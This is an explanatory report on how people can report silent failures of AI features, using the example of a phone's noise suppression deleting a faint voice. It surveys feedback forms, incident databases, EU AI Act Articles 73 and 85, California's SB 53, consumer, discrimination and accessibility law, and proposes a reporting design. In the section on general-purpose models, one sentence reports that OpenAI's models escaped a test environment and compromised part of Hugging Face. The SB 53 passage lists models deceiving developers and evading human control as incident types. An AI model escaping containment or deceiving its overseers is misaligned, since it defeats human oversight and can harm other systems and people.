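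Volunteer panels get far more replies than general surveys. In *Participant-Centered Online Active Surveillance for Adverse Events Following Vaccination*, over 90% of the participants, older people already enrolled in a vaccine trial, completed both online surveys within three days. People who join a trial are probably more conscientious than the average phone owner, so a company shouldn't expect the same response rate from its customers. But it could recruit 200 people who stutter and hear regularly from a group that might otherwise send it two reports a year. A panel can't show how common a failure is among all users. Its members also deserve to be paid, since they do work that the company would otherwise have to do.

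Developers' tests are the best way to measure a failure once somebody suspects it. A developer can play recorded speech through the feature and compare the output with the original, so the result doesn't depend on anyone noticing or complaining. But someone has to think of the right test, and Metzger and colleagues found that speech developers seldom test even for accent.

A few complaints can suggest a test, even though they can't show which group fares worst. The Pixel complaints included which voices disappeared, in which apps and on which phone. With those details, an engineer could have played recordings of 100 children and 100 adults into a Pixel 7 at the same volume and counted how many were audible at the other end.

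## Where an ordinary user can report, and what the rules leave out

Engineers can run a test like that only if the complaints reach somebody who can ask for it. Suppose Anna, who lives in the European Union, has Parkinson's disease, which has made her voice faint. Her phone's noise suppression removes much of what she says on internet calls, and her sister in California hears the gaps. In late 2026 there are at least eight places where one or both of them could complain:

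| Channel | Who may file | What counts | Who has to respond | Does anyone combine the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's feedback form | Usually anyone with the product | Anything | Nobody | Perhaps, in private |
| User forum | Anyone with an account | Anything | Nobody | Only if readers do it |
| Public incident database | Anyone | Harm involving AI | Nobody | Yes, by type of event |
| Seller, under EU consumer law | The buyer | A product that doesn't do what it should | The seller | No |
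| Equality body | Usually the person affected | Discrimination | Depends on the country | Sometimes |
| Accessibility authority | Usually the person affected | A breach of accessibility rules | Depends on the country | In the US, every two years |
| Market surveillance authority | Anyone | A breach of the EU's AI Act | The authority, in a limited way | To help decide what to inspect |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Anyone | A "critical safety incident" | Nobody, if the report comes from the public | Yearly, from 2027 |

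The channels that accept almost any complaint don't require anyone to answer it. Most channels with legal force are little help when a noise filter's only fault is that it handles one kind of voice badly.

### Forms, forums and databases

The maker's feedback form is the obvious place to start, but it is usually inside the product. Anna's sister heard the failure, but only Anna has the product.

Ordinary users can post on a forum, and outsiders can count the posts. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of ChatGPT's forum on Reddit, where posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have spotted the increase almost as it happened. But they couldn't have told from the posts what share of users did this, or whether the new model was the reason for the increase.

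The best-known public incident database, the AI Incident Database, publishes outside submissions, but its entries are typically news events, which can involve any AI product. When Dai and colleagues checked, the newest entry was about New Orleans police using banned face-recognition software. It concerned the fact that police had used the software at all, rather than any particular face it got wrong. The database also doesn't record how many calls a phone handles, so readers couldn't calculate a failure rate from a hundred reports like Anna's.

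The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI-related headlines from around the world. Anna's case won't appear there unless a journalist writes about it. The OECD also has a voluntary reporting framework, meant to make records from different countries comparable, but Anna can't send a complaint to it. The OECD's definitions matter because the EU wants its own rules to match them where possible. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that the OECD defines an AI incident as one involving actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could have caused harm is only a "hazard". Losing half a conversation with a sister doesn't obviously fit either term.

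### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does require some companies to report failures. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
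- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider, usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, must report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale, in the country where it occurred. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the report as soon as the provider has established a probable causal link between the system and the incident, and at most 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several countries.

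Article 73 doesn't cover Anna's case, for two separate reasons. The first is that it applies only to high-risk AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs, assesses credit or assists in robot surgery. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July, narrows that term. Its explanatory text excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience, which describes noise suppression well. Putting AI inside a regulated product, such as a phone, isn't enough to make it a safety component.

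The second test is severity. The European Commission's draft lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents or malfunctions, so mistaking a voice for noise would qualify as one. But nobody has to report a malfunction unless it has a serious result. An infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes with them significantly and "on a large scale". One example is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from different ethnic backgrounds, so a failure that affects some groups more than others can qualify.

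Article 73 requires a report only when the failure is a serious incident and the system is high-risk. If Anna phoned for help and died because the filter had removed her voice, that would be a serious incident, but the phone's maker would have no duty to report it under Article 73 because the filter isn't high-risk.

Suppose a hiring program scores recorded interviews, and its speech recogniser mistranscribes people who stutter, so the program marks them down. The provider might have to report this even though no one was injured, because the draft also covers indirect harm, such as when a company interviews only the candidates its software has passed. But the 15 days for reporting start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so they may never start if the rejected candidates don't learn why they failed and the provider doesn't check.

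Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it probably has little effect for now because the July amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, a company can argue that it has no high-risk systems to report on. Most systems already on the market by those dates will also stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly.

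Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under the EU AI Act. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

### The right to complain

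Under Article 85 of the Act, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act's rules may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The text given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* doesn't limit this right to customers or victims, so Anna's sister could use it too. The authority has to take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision or a repair.

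The right authority depends on who made the AI and where it runs. The European Commission's AI Office handles AI built into very large platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. It also handles most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company. National authorities handle the rest. A video maker who objects to YouTube's retouching would therefore write to the AI Office, while Anna would probably have to find the authority in her own country.

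Consumers can complain to the AI Office through an online form, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that they don't need a professional connection to the company. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, they must give their name and contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description. The office gives them a reference number and tells them if the complaint is outside its remit. With their consent, it may pass the complaint to another authority.

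A complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, though, and there probably isn't one in Anna's case. A filter that works badly for faint voices isn't a banned practice or a high-risk system, and the Act's transparency rules mainly concern things like chatbots and synthetic media.

### California's threshold

California's law on advanced AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026 and sets a far higher threshold. It covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

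- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's internal numbers, and this leads to death or injury
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe
- a catastrophic risk results in harm

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful oversight.

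Small losses can't add up to an incident of this kind, because the losses must come from a single incident of a listed type. Even if 400,000 medical bills like the $2,500 one for the Zoom lisp added up to $1 billion, the law wouldn't apply.

Members of the public can file reports through a confidential portal, described in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* by the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. It must also begin publishing annual, anonymised reports on incidents by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

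One provision that could help with smaller failures requires frontier developers to publish a way for people to contact them when they release a new model. Someone could use this contact to complain about a false summary from such a model, but the law doesn't require a reply. A phone's noise filter needs far less computing power than a frontier model, so its maker has no such duty.

### Older laws with lower thresholds

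The European Commission's *Recital 170* to the AI Act says EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights AI harms. That is optimistic, but older laws do offer Anna more than the AI Act does.

Consumer law is the simplest route. In the EU, the seller of a phone is liable for at least two years if the phone, including its software, doesn't do what buyers can reasonably expect. Anna wouldn't have to prove an injury or even know that AI was involved. She could ask for a repair or replacement and, if neither worked, her money back. A new phone of the same model would probably contain the same filter, so she might well end up with a refund. The shop would record the return, but the maker might never learn the reason for it.

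In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission takes reports from anybody and looks for patterns in them, but it doesn't resolve individual complaints.

Discrimination law doesn't require a serious injury either. EU law forbids indirect racial discrimination in the supply of goods and services. A practice is indirectly discriminatory if it appears neutral but puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the company can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Captions with twice as many errors for one ethnic group could qualify. The company might reply that the feature helps most people and that no available recogniser treats accents equally. It's hard to predict who would win. Outside the workplace, EU law leaves disability and age discrimination largely to the member states, so Anna's rights, and a child's, depend on where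 they live.

A discrimination case also needs evidence about a group, which one person can rarely collect. An equality body, a public agency that assists victims of discrimination, may be able to help. Under the July amendment, these bodies can obtain documents created under the EU's AI Act by asking the market surveillance authority. But the Act requires little paperwork for systems that aren't high-risk, so there may be no documents about a noise filter. Equality bodies can still use any powers they have under other laws to question the company directly.

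Accessibility law deals with phones more directly but may not solve Anna's problem. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied to new products since June 2025, requires that devices using speech also offer an alternative to it. A phone that lets Anna type would meet that requirement even if it still deleted her voice.

An American with a similar voice could ask the Federal Communications Commission for help with an inaccessible phone or calling service. If that failed, they could file an informal complaint, which the company would have to answer. The commission reports to Congress every two years on the number and nature of these complaints. But this process is for people with disabilities, and a child's high voice or an accent is not a disability.

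At work, the quickest route may be to ask the employer for a reasonable adjustment, such as having the administrator turn off noise suppression for people who dial in to Teams meetings.

### Models from other industries

American banks must reply to customer complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the firm, which normally has 15 days to respond, or up to 60 in harder cases. The bureau also publishes complaints in a database that names the firm but not the customer. If phone makers had to do the same, Anna would at least get an answer, and the company couldn't claim it had never heard of the problem.

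That system suits loans better than sound filters, though, because a bank can look up the loan a customer is complaining about, but a phone maker has no recording of Anna's call. The phone maker could meet its duty by advising her to restart the phone, without fixing the filter.

Security researchers who find a hole in a program can often report it through a set procedure, with a promise that the company won't sue them. Longpre and colleagues (2025) use this as a model for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. They propose standard report forms, legal protection for researchers, and a way to pass a report on to every company the flaw might affect. Passing reports on would suit the problem of missing voices, because owners of Pixel, Fairphone and Asus phones described much the same symptom but had no common place to report it.

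Dai and colleagues consider flaw disclosure an important start but not enough, because it generally deals with one report at a time. That approach works for a flaw that a researcher can demonstrate on demand, but less well for an uneven failure, which shows only when reports are combined.

Gailmard and colleagues (2025) draw on reporting systems in fields such as public health and transport. In the US, for example, pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports, even about mistakes that hurt nobody, to a programme that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. Reports about silent failures could work the same way, with an independent organisation accepting them however minor the failure. But pilots have training that helps them recognise a near miss and are in the cockpit when it happens, whereas Anna can't hear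 how her side of the call sounds at the other end.

### The case against wider duties

The strongest argument for high thresholds is volume. Suppose a feature with 100 million users fails for 1% of them each month, and 1% of those affected report it. That makes 10,000 reports a month. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about ten full-time staff, which a company of that size can afford. A regulator that received every report about 500 such features would need about 5,000. The European Commission defends its focus on serious incidents by arguing that, without a filter, authorities could receive a flood of reports that need no action from them.

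Cost matters most to small companies. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening companies that aren't at the frontier of AI development, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. Neither California nor the EU seems likely to introduce a general duty to report minor failures in the near future.

People can also abuse a complaint system. Credit bureaus have long objected that credit-repair businesses flood the finance database with near-identical complaints, and a rival or an angry online group could do the same to a phone maker. If journalists ranked products by number of complaints, a company could also make its product look safer by hiding the report button.

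Privacy is a harder problem. Call recordings are sensitive evidence, and so is information about health and ethnic origin, which EU law specially protects. The July amendment allows providers of any AI system to use such information to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

Some reports will be honest mistakes, because listeners who can't hear someone usually can't tell whether the filter or the connection is at fault. An easy reporting button would collect complaints about both, so penalizing companies for every report would be unfair and could give them a reason to make reporting harder.

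These are good arguments against sending every complaint to a regulator or punishing companies for the number of complaints they receive, but much weaker arguments against requiring a large company to collect reports itself and publish the totals.

### What a channel for silent failures would need

No one has tested a complete channel of this kind for noise suppression, but the evidence on how users notice, test and report failures suggests five requirements.

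The call screen should show that noise suppression is on and whose voice it affects, with the switch beside it. Knowing whose voice is filtered might have steered Pixel owners away from Clear Calling. Anna still couldn't tell from the screen that her voice had vanished, but when her sister told her, she would have reason to suspect noise suppression.

Anna's sister needs a button marked "I can't hear someone". Most internet calls use the same app at both ends, so the app's maker could provide one. Pressing it should help immediately, for example by telling Anna that her sister can't hear her and offering to turn suppression off. People have more reason to press a button that may fix the call than one that only sends feedback.

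The app could then ask Anna's sister whether she can hear now. This would be a crude version of the switch test that families tried at home, repeated over far more calls. If turning suppression off restored the voice in 70% of several thousand calls, and waiting did so in 20%, the company would have strong evidence that the filter was causing the problem. The button can't help someone listening on a landline.

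**Automatic details.** The report should automatically include the phone model, software versions and settings in use, which few people would look up. It could also include how much sound the filter had just removed, as a number rather than a recording. Suppose 1,000 listeners press the button, and the filter is to blame in 100 cases. If the filter had removed a lot of sound in 90 of those cases and in 180 of the other 900, engineers who start with these 270 calls will find that a third are filter failures, compared with a tenth of all reports.

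The app's maker should be able to pass these details to the phone's maker, as Longpre and colleagues' proposal would allow. Otherwise, a complaint to WhatsApp about a Pixel's filter might never reach Google.

The listener could say whether the missing voice belonged to an adult or a child, and the speaker could choose to mention an accent, a stutter or a condition such as Anna's. Describing the voice is often more useful than giving a demographic category, and some people will find it less intrusive. For comparison, the app should occasionally ask the same questions after calls in which nobody pressed the button. Anyone should be able to skip the questions, and companies should keep the answers separate from names and phone numbers.

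Companies should publish the number of reports alongside the number of calls for each version of the software. Suppose one version produces 2,000 reports in 40 million calls and the next produces 1,500 in 10 million. The total has fallen by a quarter, but the rate has tripled, from 50 to 150 per million calls. Companies should also publish how many people could see the report button, so that hiding it doesn't make a product look better. They should leave out any group so small that its figures might identify someone.

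The totals will do little good if nobody has to act on them. A company could announce in advance what would trigger an investigation, such as the rate doubling after an update or one group accounting for well over its share of reports. It could then publish what it found and which version fixed the problem, so Anna would know whether to install the update or return the phone.
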